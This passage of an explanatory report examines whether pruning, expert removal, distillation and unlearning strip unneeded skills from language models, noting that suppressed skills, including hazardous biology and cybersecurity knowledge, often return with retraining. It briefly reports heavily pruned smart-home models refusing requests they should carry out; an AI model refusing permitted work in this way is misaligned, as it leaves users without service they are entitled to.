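For models with 125 million parameters, the result was reversed. At large budgets, specialists with no shared training did better than the model trained on everything. Part of the reason is probably how much text each specialist received. Without a shared stage, each gets a sixteenth of the budget, which is about 17 tokens per parameter for the larger models on a budget of 360 billion tokens, and 100 for the smaller ones on 200 billion. A small model also has less room for the other 15 domains. The larger specialists may therefore have done worse mainly because they had too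 little text, rather than because learning one domain requires training on the others.

When specialist text is scarce, the stage at which a model first sees it also matters. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), researchers at DatologyAI compared two ways to train models for chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million specialist tokens for each field. The first method trained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it on specialist text. The second mixed the specialist text into the general training data from the start, as 1 to 5 percent of the total, and then fine-tuned on it as well. The second method produced better specialists in all three fields. For proofs, a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way beat one with 3 billion that had seen the specialist text only during fine-tuning.

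Training the smaller model costs more than fine-tuning an existing larger one, but the company saves money on every use. DatologyAI's researchers estimate that the savings cover the extra cost after about a trillion tokens of use. This is the kind of cost pressure Drexler described, and it favours a smaller model. However, the models trained early on specialist text, which were the better specialists, also kept more of their general knowledge during fine-tuning than ordinary models did. They needed less adjustment, so fine-tuning overwrote less of what they had already learned.

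The general text also kept the models from memorizing the specialist text. One model had been trained on the music data about 33 times before fine-tuning, yet it overfitted less than a model that was first trained on that data during fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) similarly found, for code and mathematics, that keeping some general data worked better than switching entirely to specialist data.

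### Strong systems that never trained broadly

Chess programs can become extremely strong without any broad training. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a computer rating list from April 2026 put Leela, which learns from its own games, at 3444 with its search program, and Stockfish, which relies mainly on search, at 3652. Google DeepMind also trained a network with 270 million parameters to choose moves without search, using positions that Stockfish had evaluated. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess.

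The DeepMind network's skill is also narrow. Its play drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, according to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). Very little of the skill carries over, even though the pieces move by almost the same rules.

A narrowly trained model won't necessarily beat a language model, though. *CHSM8* (2026) tested three small chess networks against QUEEN, a language model that reasons before it moves. QUEEN, rated 2354, won 81 to 86 percent of the games. Another language model, trained on chess problems but not whole games, won none of its 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish.

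Some of the smallest narrow systems solve puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, where a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The Singapore laboratory Sapient introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in 2025. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which applies a two-layer network repeatedly to improve its answer. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced InfiLoop, which adds a way to keep good intermediate results that later repetitions would otherwise overwrite.

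| Network | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (2025) | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM (2025) | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| InfiLoop (2026) | 7 million | 97.9% | 87.4% | 49.1% | 13.6% |

DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, solved none of the Sudokus or mazes and 15.8 percent of ARC-AGI-1. But Jolicoeur-Martineau also lists a system built on the general model Grok 4 that scored much higher than all three small networks, with 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. These comparisons date from 2025, and general models have improved a lot since.

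A version of TRM designed for small grids raised the Sudoku score to 87.4 percent but solved no mazes, much as Drexler's race car can't carry passengers. Giving that version four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions, lowered its Sudoku score to 79.5 percent, apparently because the larger network overfitted. These networks are small but not fast. InfiLoop's Sudoku score keeps rising beyond 20,000 layer applications, so InfiLoop resembles the short, slow programs that a penalty on size alone would favour.

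Even these systems benefit from some breadth within their own domain. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, retrained HRM on only the example pairs from the 400 puzzles it would have to solve, leaving out the other 560 training puzzles. Its score fell from 41 to 31 percent. ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance came from training on the target puzzles, and guessed that a network trained on one puzzle at a time would score about 21 percent. If so, training on other puzzles accounts for nearly half of the original score.

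Practice on related puzzles can also make new ones quicker to learn. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), a tiny network trained for more than 700,000 steps on 1,280 public puzzles. After only 12,500 more steps on a competition's puzzles, it scored 6.67 percent on unseen ARC-AGI-2 tasks, within a computing limit that ruled out training from scratch.

### What makes narrow training possible

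Chess and Sudoku have complete rules, so a computer can produce and check large numbers of examples. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes how AlphaZero, whose method Leela follows, played millions of games against itself. For Sudoku, researchers turned 1,000 puzzles into about a million by swapping digits and rearranging the grid in ways that keep the solution valid. The network also needs no knowledge of the outside world, because the input contains all the information required to find the answer.

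Such domains may also supply their own easier problems. A network that learns by playing against itself starts with an opponent as weak as it is, and the opponent improves at the same rate. The easier early games prepare it gradually for hard positions, a little like the atomic problems in the parity experiment.

A service that answers insurance letters has none of these advantages. A company may have only a few thousand good replies to learn from, no simulator can check whether a new reply is right, and the letters can involve subjects as varied as burst pipes, divorces and stolen violins. Drexler's later view, that general models make it easier to build specialized services, fits this kind of work much better than it fits chess.

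But a service that needs breadth during training may not need it afterwards. Once a parity network has learned the composite problem, it no longer has to answer the atomic ones. It still has to compute the four sums, though, so removing its ability to report them separately would save almost nothing. By contrast, a finished insurance model could probably do without its knowledge of chess openings, which may have helped only by adding to the volume of training text.

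Whether a developer can extract such knowledge from a general model depends on how the model works inside. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If the model's abilities come from many separate mechanisms, a developer could in principle move the relevant ones into a small specialist model. If they come from a single algorithm, it could be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one.

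## Does pruning remove the skills a task does not need?

A company that starts from a general model and wants a lean service must remove part of the model. Pruning does this most literally, so it is a good test of the third premise of Drexler's argument, that a builder can remove surplus capabilities without harming performance on the task.

### How pruning picks its targets

A developer first ranks the parts of a network, such as its neurons, by how much the task depends on them. The direct method is to ablate a part, which means setting its weights to zero, and see how the loss changes on examples of the task. This gives the part's ablation score:

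s = | average of (loss with the part − loss without it) |

The developer then deletes parts in order, starting with the lowest score, until the network is small enough.

Ablation needs a separate test for every part, and even a small language model has more than 100,000 neurons. The attribution score estimates the same quantity for all of them at once, using the gradient:

ŝ = | Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ)(−θᵢ) |, summed over the weights θᵢ in the part

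Suppose a neuron has two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, and the loss has gradients of 0.04 and 0.05 for them. Setting the weights to zero changes the first by −0.5 and the second by +0.2. The predicted change in loss is −0.02 + 0.01 = −0.01, and the score is the size of that change, 0.01. The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the weights go to zero, which is often wrong for large weights.

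Both scores measure only how much a part affects the task. A neuron that helps with both insurance letters and chess gets a high score and stays. A neuron whose removal would improve the letters also gets a high score and stays, because the scores use absolute values.

After pruning, developers repair the damage with a short round of training on the task. Researchers can do the same with an unwanted skill to test whether the model relearns it.

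### Parity networks and handwritten digits

Michaud and colleagues pruned parity networks that had learned two families of skills, each with three atomic problems and one composite problem. After a network was pruned for one composite problem, 1,000 further training steps often restored part of its ability to solve the other. This may be because some neurons had high ablation scores for skills in both families, even though the two families depend on different bits. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping unrelated skills separate, so how much they overlap depends partly on chance.

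The penalty that removed the unwanted skill from these networks was the group lasso. The researchers added it to the loss for 10,000 steps of training on the wanted composite:

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

Each group g contains all the weights going into and out of one neuron. The penalty R is the sum of the groups' overall sizes. The researchers multiplied R by λ = 0.001, so training minimized L + 0.001 × R.

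Like the L1 penalty, the group lasso can shrink weights to exactly zero, but it removes whole neurons instead of single weights. The penalty is also lower when weights are concentrated in fewer neurons. Four neurons with one weight of 1 each add 4 to the penalty, while one neuron with four weights of 1 adds 2. Weight decay, which depends on the sum of the squared weights, is the same for both arrangements.

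After this training, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing the wanted skill. They could not recover the unwanted skill even in lightly pruned networks, so the training with the penalty had probably already removed it, and pruning then removed what was left.

Their next experiment used a more natural task, recognizing handwritten digits. The starting network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and identified 98.7 percent of test digits correctly. The narrow task was to recognize only the even digits. The researchers compared how many neurons and training examples each method needed to produce a smaller network with 97 percent accuracy.

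Pruning did better than both distillation and training a small network from scratch. Aggressive pruning could reliably reach 97 percent accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other methods could not. The best approach was often to prune the network quickly, accept a large drop in accuracy, and then recover it with further training. The group lasso also worked, but the results depended heavily on its settings.

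This shows that a network for even digits can be very small, which supports Drexler's claim that leaner systems exist. But Michaud and colleagues did not test the pruned networks on odd digits, so nobody knows whether they could still recognize a 7 or, if not, could have relearned to do so from a few examples.

### A language model pruned at random

Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, for the narrow task of predicting the next token in Python code. They removed neurons and dimensions of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Pruned and retrained models needed much less training text to reach a given loss than small models trained from random parameters, whether or not those small models learned by imitating a larger one. The comparison leaves out the text that Meta used to train Llama. That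 is reasonable for a company that can download the model, but the narrow model's advantage came from that earlier, broad training.

More surprisingly, it hardly mattered after recovery training which parts the researchers had removed. In one comparison, they deleted half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions, choosing them either by attribution score or at random. The model pruned by attribution had a better starting point, but it needed 5,365 steps of recovery training to return to the original loss of about 1.3. At the same step, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

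Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons, and Python depends on 400 of them while everything else depends on the other 600. A developer who cuts the model to 500 neurons can keep all 400 Python neurons, while a random 500 would include only about 200 of them and leave recovery training with much more to rebuild. But if every skill draws a little on all 1,000 neurons, any 500 hold about half of what each skill uses. It then makes little difference which neurons the developer keeps, because none of them serve only the skills the task doesn't need.

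The random-pruning result fits the second picture but doesn't establish it. Attribution scores may have been a poor guide to what to prune. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with true ablation scores was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions, so the choice of dimensions was close to random even when attribution scores guided it. The recovery training may also have been long enough to restore what random pruning removed. The researchers did not measure the pruned models' skills outside Python.

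Later experiments found more specialization. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied models already specialized for math or programming. They ranked each neuron by how much more active it was on the model's own task than on reading questions and everyday conversation, then removed the lowest-ranked 5 to 35 percent. Before recovery training, this preserved more accuracy than random pruning in every model and at every pruning level. Performance collapsed completely when they removed about 10 percent of neurons from the top of the ranking.

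Some neurons matter far more to a task than others, but removing even the lowest-ranked ones lowered scores. Deleting the bottom 10 percent reduced a 7-billion-parameter programming model's score from 85.4 to 79.3 percent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 62.8 to 45.1 percent. The smaller model evidently had few neurons that were unnecessary for programming.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found that removing randomly chosen attention heads from the language model GPT-2-XL raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to 147. By contrast, removing heads identified as redundant using a benchmark largely preserved performance on that benchmark and substantially reduced how many passages of training text the models repeated word for word. Most services don't need to recite training text, so in this case careful pruning reduced an ability the task didn't need.

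### What general pruning costs first

Most pruning researchers try to keep a model's abilities broad, but their work still shows which abilities a model loses first when a developer cuts its size without a particular task in mind. Much of this work involves setting individual weights to zero, which makes a model sparse. In a model at 40 percent sparsity, 40 percent of the weights in the pruned layers have been set to zero.

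In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned six language models with up to 33 billion parameters and measured how many weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5 percent in relative terms. They could remove 30 to 40 percent when the models had to answer questions from memory, and 50 to 60 percent when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. With 60 percent of their weights removed, the models could also still learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt. Models trained at a smaller size from the start showed the same pattern.

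These models lost facts before they lost the ability to work with new information. They are closer to the compact general learner Drexler imagined in 2015 than to the lean translator he described in 2019.

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, follow this order only partly. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025), the largest pruned model was a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. MuSiQue contains questions that require several remembered facts, and answers that overlap with the right one get partial credit. FOLIO tests logical deduction, and Temporal Sequences tests working out when a person could have done something from a timetable of their day.

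| Weights removed | MuSiQue (facts) | AIME 2024 (math) | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.8 | 63.3% | 78.8% | 100% |
| 30% | 21.4 | 63.3% | 79.3% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 13.8 | 56.7% | 73.9% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 12.8 | 26.7% | 70.9% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 6.4 | 0% | 65.0% | 95.6% |
| 70% | 2.2 | 0% | 49.8% | 15.6% |

Scores on factual questions fell first, between 30 and 40 percent sparsity, followed by hard math between 40 and 50 percent. Scores on easier reasoning tests held up until 60 percent or later, so difficulty matters as well as the type of ability. The order was less clear in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its AIME score fell from 66.7 to 30 percent by 50 percent sparsity, while its MuSiQue score only moved from 9.4 to 9.3 because the model had few of the relevant facts before pruning. Each figure comes from a single run, and AIME has only 30 problems.

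Even a score of zero doesn't prove that pruning has destroyed a model's reasoning. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked at math problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model could solve before pruning. As sparsity increased from 50 to 60 percent, the share of attempts that never reached a final answer rose from 3.8 to 16.8 percent, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent.

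The pruned model often got stuck in a loop. At 60 percent sparsity, 41 percent of its unfinished attempts on a standard math test already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. Letting the models write four times as much helped very few attempts. The researchers then found a direction in the models' internal values that separated attempts that finished from attempts that looped. Adding this direction while the models ran, without changing their weights, improved accuracy across six models. Part of the ability that seemed lost was therefore still present in the models.

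Models that follow instructions can fail in a similar way. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned Llama 3.1 8B by removing whole neurons and attention heads. At 30 percent pruning, its score for following explicit instructions fell from 74 to 41 percent. Its knowledge and reasoning scores declined more gradually and were still above half their original level at 50 percent pruning. In a related test on school math problems, garbled or endlessly repeating answers rose from 0.3 percent before pruning to 27 percent at 50 percent pruning. A company that saw only the falling math score might mistake these failures for a loss of arithmetic skill.

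Pruning can remove the details a narrow service needs before it removes more general patterns, which is the opposite of what the company wants. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) tested models that turn requests into commands for household devices. As pruning increased, the models began choosing the wrong device or setting before they began choosing the wrong kind of action. For example, a pruned model might correctly choose to dim a light but pick the wrong lamp. Heavy pruning could also make the models refuse requests they should have carried out.

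### Keeping one domain's experts

Mixture-of-experts models should be the easiest large models to narrow, because they already consist of separate blocks. A developer can record which experts the router uses on examples from one domain and delete the rest. This mainly saves memory.

Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts in each layer. Jha ranked the experts by how heavily the router weighted them and how large their outputs were, using a text sample that was 70 percent programming and 30 percent general. Lower perplexity again means better predictions.

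| Experts kept | Total parameters | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on general chat | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.0 billion | 5.38 | 5.20 | 89.0% | 77.2% |
| Half | 19.0 billion | 5.49 | 12.00 | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| A quarter | 10.9 billion | 5.45 | 30.92 | 78.7% | 65.9% |

With half its experts removed, the model did as well as before on HumanEval+ and 4.5 points worse on MBPP+, both sets of programming problems, while its perplexity on general chat more than doubled. Of these language-model experiments, this one best supports Drexler's third premise, because most of the damage was to abilities that a programming service doesn't need.

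This result depended on how experts were chosen. Choosing them at random ruined the model, and the ranking that worked best for Qwen did badly on a model from Google's Gemma family. Jha also tried ranking experts by how much more they contributed to programming than to general text, but quality fell as this comparison got more weight in the ranking. Some experts are evidently needed for both programming and general text, and a method that selects only for specialists discards them.

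High perplexity on general chat also doesn't show which other skills the model has lost. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured some of them directly in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. For each domain, they used only 25 examples to choose which 128 of the 256 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1 to keep, then tested the pruned model on other domains.

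| Test | Full model | Pruned for math | Pruned for programming | Pruned for science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (AIME 2024) | 77.1% | 79.2% | 38.0% | 64.6% |
| Programming | 63.3% | 46.1% | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Science | 70.9% | 46.9% | 39.9% | 70.1% |
| Medicine | 92.7% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 75.9% |
| Finance | 82.1% | 58.2% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| Operating a computer | 40.5% | 3.5% | 16.0% | 4.2% |

Every model pruned for a domain kept nearly all its skill in that domain. Its other skills weakened, but most were far from gone. The model pruned for programming still solved about half as many competition math problems as the full model, which is much more than a programming service would normally need. The ability to operate a computer came closest to disappearing. Pruning for one domain also protected some other skills better than random pruning did. The model pruned for math scored 46 percent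 on programming, compared with 21 percent for a model that kept a random half of its experts.

Dong and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing the experts that ranked in the top 128 for math but not for programming or science. The math score fell from 77.1 to 67.3 percent, while the other two scores changed by less than 2 points. The model therefore had some experts specific to math, but it still did fairly well at math without them.

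*PreMoE* (2025) helps explain these results. It reports that in DeepSeek-R1, different domains shared 80 to 86 percent of their 128 most important experts, but only 28 to 42 percent of their top 16 and 4 to 16 percent of their top two. A developer who keeps 128 experts for math therefore also keeps most of the experts that programming needs.

Pruning more experts would separate the domains more, but it also starts to hurt performance on the target task. When Dong and colleagues kept 64 experts per layer, a model pruned for math still scored 72.8 percent on math, but one pruned for medicine fell from 92.7 to 26.6 percent on medicine. For some domains, a developer can't isolate the specialized experts without first removing shared experts that the domain relies on.

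### When pruning does remove a skill

Pruning seems to do what Drexler's argument requires only if two conditions hold. The first is that the developer ranks the parts by their importance to the task alone. Salim and colleagues showed how much this matters by pruning a Llama model, using either school math problems or text from books to score its parts. The general score below is the average over multiple-choice tests on which guessing would give about 25 percent.

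| Parts removed | Math score, ranked by math | Math score, ranked by books | General score, ranked by math | General score, ranked by books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 72.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 10% | 70.8% | 18.7% | 51.1% | 50.5% |
| 30% | 50.6% | 4.2% | 39.9% | 36.8% |
| 50% | 19.6% | 1.5% | 29.5% | 28.3% |

Ranking the parts using math examples preserved far more math ability, but surplus general knowledge declined at about the same rate either way. In this model, even math examples couldn't preserve math ability through a deep cut, because removing half the parts took out too much that math depended on.

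Other studies support the first half of this result. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025), the choice of examples used to guide pruning made little difference at 20 to 30 percent sparsity. At higher levels, math or programming prompts worked better than general web text, and adding the model's own written reasoning worked best. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models kept essentially all their skill at school math after a quarter of their experts were removed, as long as math problems were used to choose which ones. But at the 50 percent level, changing the domain changed only about a third of the removed experts, so most of those removed for one task would also have been removed for another.

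The second condition is that the network is reorganized before pruning. Ranking can only choose among the parts that training produced, so if two skills share a part, no ranking can keep one skill and delete the other. In the parity networks, the group lasso reorganized the network. Most of the language-model studies that reported scores outside the task pruned the network without reorganizing it first.

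Without that reorganization, a low score after pruning is weak evidence that a skill is gone. Siam and colleagues removed 35 percent of the neurons from their larger programming model, and its score fell from 85.4 to 43.3 percent. Two passes of LoRA training on about 7,000 examples raised it to 68.3 percent. Programming was the skill they wanted to keep, and they had no comparison model that had never learned to program. Still, if a company prunes its model for insurance letters, anyone who retrains it on a few thousand programming examples could probably restore some of its programming ability about as easily.

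Cost pressure gives developers little reason to meet the second condition. Michaud and colleagues tried the group lasso on Llama-3.2-1B, training it on Python for 70,000 steps. This made the model easier to prune but slightly worsened its predictions, and plain pruning followed by recovery training seemed a more efficient way to get a small Python model. A company trying to save money would therefore skip the group lasso, the step that removed the unwanted skill in the parity networks.

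A provider might also skip pruning. Jha compared pruned models with full models that used quantization, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Quantization deletes no experts, and it did at least as well as pruning on programming whenever the full model fit in the available memory at three bits per weight or more. Pruning did better only when memory was tighter than that.

Many engineers also see surplus capability as a merit. *TENP* (2026) describes a method for pruning mixture-of-experts models with data from a single domain, such as math or science. Outside that domain, the pruned models did better than those pruned with rival methods, and the paper presents this as a more important advantage than their results within the domain.

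## Does distillation leave unneeded capabilities behind?

A pruned network still contains weights from the general model it came from, but a distilled student doesn't have to, because it learns from the teacher's outputs. A company could give a general teacher a million insurance letters, train a small student to answer them in the same way, and expect the student not to learn the teacher's other abilities. Michaud and colleagues found that distillation needed more training text than pruning to produce a good narrow model, but the extra text might be justified if distillation removed the unneeded abilities.

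### What the student learns to match

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the usual form of the method. The teacher computes a score zᵢ for each possible answer i and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. It is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The student turns its own scores into probabilities qᵢ at the same temperature, and training minimizes the divergence between the two distributions:

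loss = T² Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The loss is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. The factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients at higher temperatures.

*Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives an example with three classes, which could be "van", "bus" and "bicycle". For one picture, the teacher's probabilities are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and a temperature of 3 softens them to 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. A student that outputs 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04 picks the right vehicle but treats a van as more similar to a bicycle than to a bus. Its loss is 0.042 at a temperature of 1 and 0.34 at a temperature of 3, so the higher temperature penalizes this mistake about eight times as heavily, while training on the plain label "van" wouldn't penalize it.

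For a language model, the classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and training averages the loss only over positions in the texts the developer chooses. If those texts are all insurance letters, the loss doesn't reward the student for explaining tax law. But the teacher's probabilities on those letters can still reveal a good deal about the teacher's other abilities.

Hinton and colleagues found that a student network can learn to recognize a handwritten digit it was never shown. They trained a student on a teacher's softened output probabilities but left out every picture of a 3. The student still recognized 87 percent of the 3s in the test, and 98.6 percent after the researchers adjusted one number that controls how readily it answers "3". Another student saw only 7s and 8s, and with a similar adjustment it identified 86.8 percent of all the test digits. The teacher's probabilities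 for a badly written 2 or 8 show how much it resembles a 3, and the student could learn the shape of a 3 from many such examples.

Memorized facts can pass from teacher to student in the same way. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) describes teachers that had memorized a fixed list of inputs and answers. Students trained on their teacher's probabilities for part of the list also learned something about the rest.

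A developer who wants a model that reads only even digits can delete the outputs for odd ones. It is much harder to remove a language model's ability to write limericks while keeping its ability to write insurance letters, because both use mostly the same tokens.

### Two students that behave alike

The relearning test needs a comparison model that has a similar background and lacks only the skill in question. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained such models themselves. ("Unlearning" means making a trained model lose a chosen skill or body of knowledge.)

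In the language experiment, a model with 100 million parameters trained on a billion tokens of English, the skill to keep, and a billion tokens of Korean, the skill to remove. A second model of the same design trained on English alone. In a separate experiment, models with 300 million parameters learned arithmetic, with addition and subtraction as the skills to keep and multiplication and division as the skills to remove.

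The English-only model then served as the teacher for two students. One student began as the full bilingual model, and the other began with random weights. Both trained on English and Korean text to match the teacher's probabilities, so they learned to predict Korean text as badly as a model never trained on Korean. Both students' divergence from the teacher fell almost to zero.

To measure what remained, the researchers trained each model on Korean for up to 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1 percent of the Korean text in the bilingual model's original training. The student that had started as the bilingual model quickly regained its Korean, while the one that had started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher, which had never learned it before. The arithmetic experiment showed the same pattern.

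The first student's Korean was therefore suppressed, and the second student had none to regain. Testing their ordinary answers could not have revealed this difference, because the two gave nearly identical outputs in both languages.

### Teachers that only hide the skill

A developer who already had a good model without the unwanted skill could deploy it without distilling it. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with teachers that had learned the skill and then gone through one of three standard unlearning methods. The first method raises the model's loss on examples of the unwanted skill, the second trains the model to give all answers equal probability on those examples, and the third scrambles some of the model's internal values when it processes those examples. All three also train the model to preserve the wanted skill.

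These methods work well until the model is retrained. In the arithmetic experiment, the equal-probability method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 to about 1 percent, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88 to 80 percent. But in the relearning test, the unlearned models soon recovered the missing skills.

The researchers then distilled each unlearned model into a student that started with random weights. The students relearned the unwanted skills much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had them. The students had therefore not acquired most of the hidden capability that remained in their teachers.

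The teacher's quality still mattered. The scrambling method produced a teacher with arithmetic accuracy of 62 percent on the wanted skills and 6.8 percent on the unwanted ones, and distilling that teacher gave a weaker result.

### Partial damage at a lower price

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. They call this method UNDO. It changes every weight according to the formula

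new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + αβ × noise

where α (alpha) sets the amount of damage and β (beta) the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. The damaged copy then learns from the outputs of the undamaged one until it has regained at least 95 percent of its performance on the wanted skill, or until the training text runs out.

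More damage made the unwanted skill slower to return, but it also made the repair take longer. An α of 0.2 was enough to help with Korean, while multiplication and division needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO made a skill as hard to relearn as it would be for a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation that retraining would take. Shrinking the weights mattered more than adding noise, and shrinking all of them without noise could also work.

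The method worked less well on an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, from which the team tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The knowledge returned more slowly, but scores on a broad test of general knowledge fell by 4.88 percent on average, and other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off. The repair used only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training, and Lee and colleagues suspect this was too little.

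### A fresh start or a smaller model?

The students with random weights had exactly as many parameters as their teachers, so the fresh start removed the unwanted skill, rather than a reduction in size. This complicates the argument from cost pressure. A company that wants to save money has good reason to use a small student, but also to start with a pretrained one, because somebody else has already paid for most of the training. Jiang and colleagues started with pretrained students when they shortened the reasoning of two small models.

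In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the student that most resembles a pretrained one began as the bilingual model. It learned from a teacher that had no Korean ability, but it still kept its own Korean in suppressed form. A small pretrained student that learns to answer insurance letters will probably keep many of its unneeded capabilities in the same way, however narrow its teacher is. It may have fewer of them than a large model, but only because it learned less in pretraining.

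Starting with a fresh model creates a different problem, because models trained only on specialist text do badly when that text is scarce, as Grangier and colleagues found. A developer with a few thousand insurance letters would probably add a large amount of general text, and a student trained on a general teacher's outputs for that text also learns the teacher's general abilities. Lee and colleagues avoided this only for skills they had picked out in advance, using labelled examples equal to less than 0.01 percent of the training data. That is a small amount of labelling for one skill, but Drexler's argument requires a process that removes whatever the task doesn't need, including skills nobody has thought to list.

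*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay by Lee, gives a more hopeful view of the economics. Companies already distil large models to reduce running costs, so unlearning a dangerous skill first would add little expense if they would have used a student with random weights anyway. Lee is pessimistic about cheaper methods, arguing that a network's weights support many behaviours at once, so the cost of truly removing one depends on how much of the shared structure has to change. Heavy damage to the network makes removal possible, but a developer still has to check that the skill is gone.

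### How fine-tuning hides a skill, then erodes it

Before Lee and colleagues' experiments, researchers already had evidence that fine-tuning mostly suppresses skills. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they knew exactly. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string, and the researchers fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every string has two more b's than a's, for example, a model can count the b's by counting the a's and adding two.

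The models often learned shortcuts of this kind. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, because it changes the output but leaves the original ability almost untouched. A simple probe could still recover the old answer from the model's internal values. When the researchers retrained the models on the original task, the old ability returned after only a few training steps.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about knowledge in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They argue that when a model starts doing badly on old material after new training, it often still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

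A later experiment, in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), shows this especially clearly. The researchers taught a model facts about two groups of invented people, then trained it only on facts about new people. The answers for the new people came from the same range as those for the second group, as if the first group all lived in Europe and everyone else in Asia. Recall of facts about the first group soon collapsed. It then partly recovered, although those facts never reappeared in training, and later declined again slowly.

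This happened because early training pushed all the model's answers in one direction, which in the invented example would be towards Asian cities. Once the model had learned the new people one by one, this general push got in the way, and further training reversed it. The late decline happened because small changes to individual facts gradually built up, and that damage was permanent.

A company that tests its fine-tuned model early may therefore see a very low score on a skill that is almost entirely intact. But with enough further training, the skill can really disappear.

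Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long a model takes to forget a language during fine-tuning. They trained an eight-layer model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100. Until about step 100, training on French text again restored the language immediately. After that, the model's internal representation of French began to break down, and relearning became much harder. Results were similar for English and Turkish, which have less structure in common.

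Experiments with an artificial grammar helped explain the delay. The training examples vary at random from step to step, so each update also moves the weights slightly at random. These random movements partly cancel, so the total drift grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Reducing the learning rate to a third therefore made suppression take about three times as long and the loss of the underlying representation about nine times as long.

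Luo and colleagues changed the training so that it stopped suppressing the forms the model no longer used, and the representations of those forms decayed at the same rate as before. The skill was lost to accumulated noise, and nothing in training rewarded freeing the capacity it occupied. Weight decay does add such a pressure, and when it was strong enough it made the skill disappear sooner, but at the language-model values used earlier it would do little in a short run.

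Pressure to save money can even protect surplus skills, because cheaper fine-tuning runs are usually shorter. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. The hundred-step threshold also comes from one small model, and Luo and colleagues only sometimes saw a similar separation in larger code-writing models.

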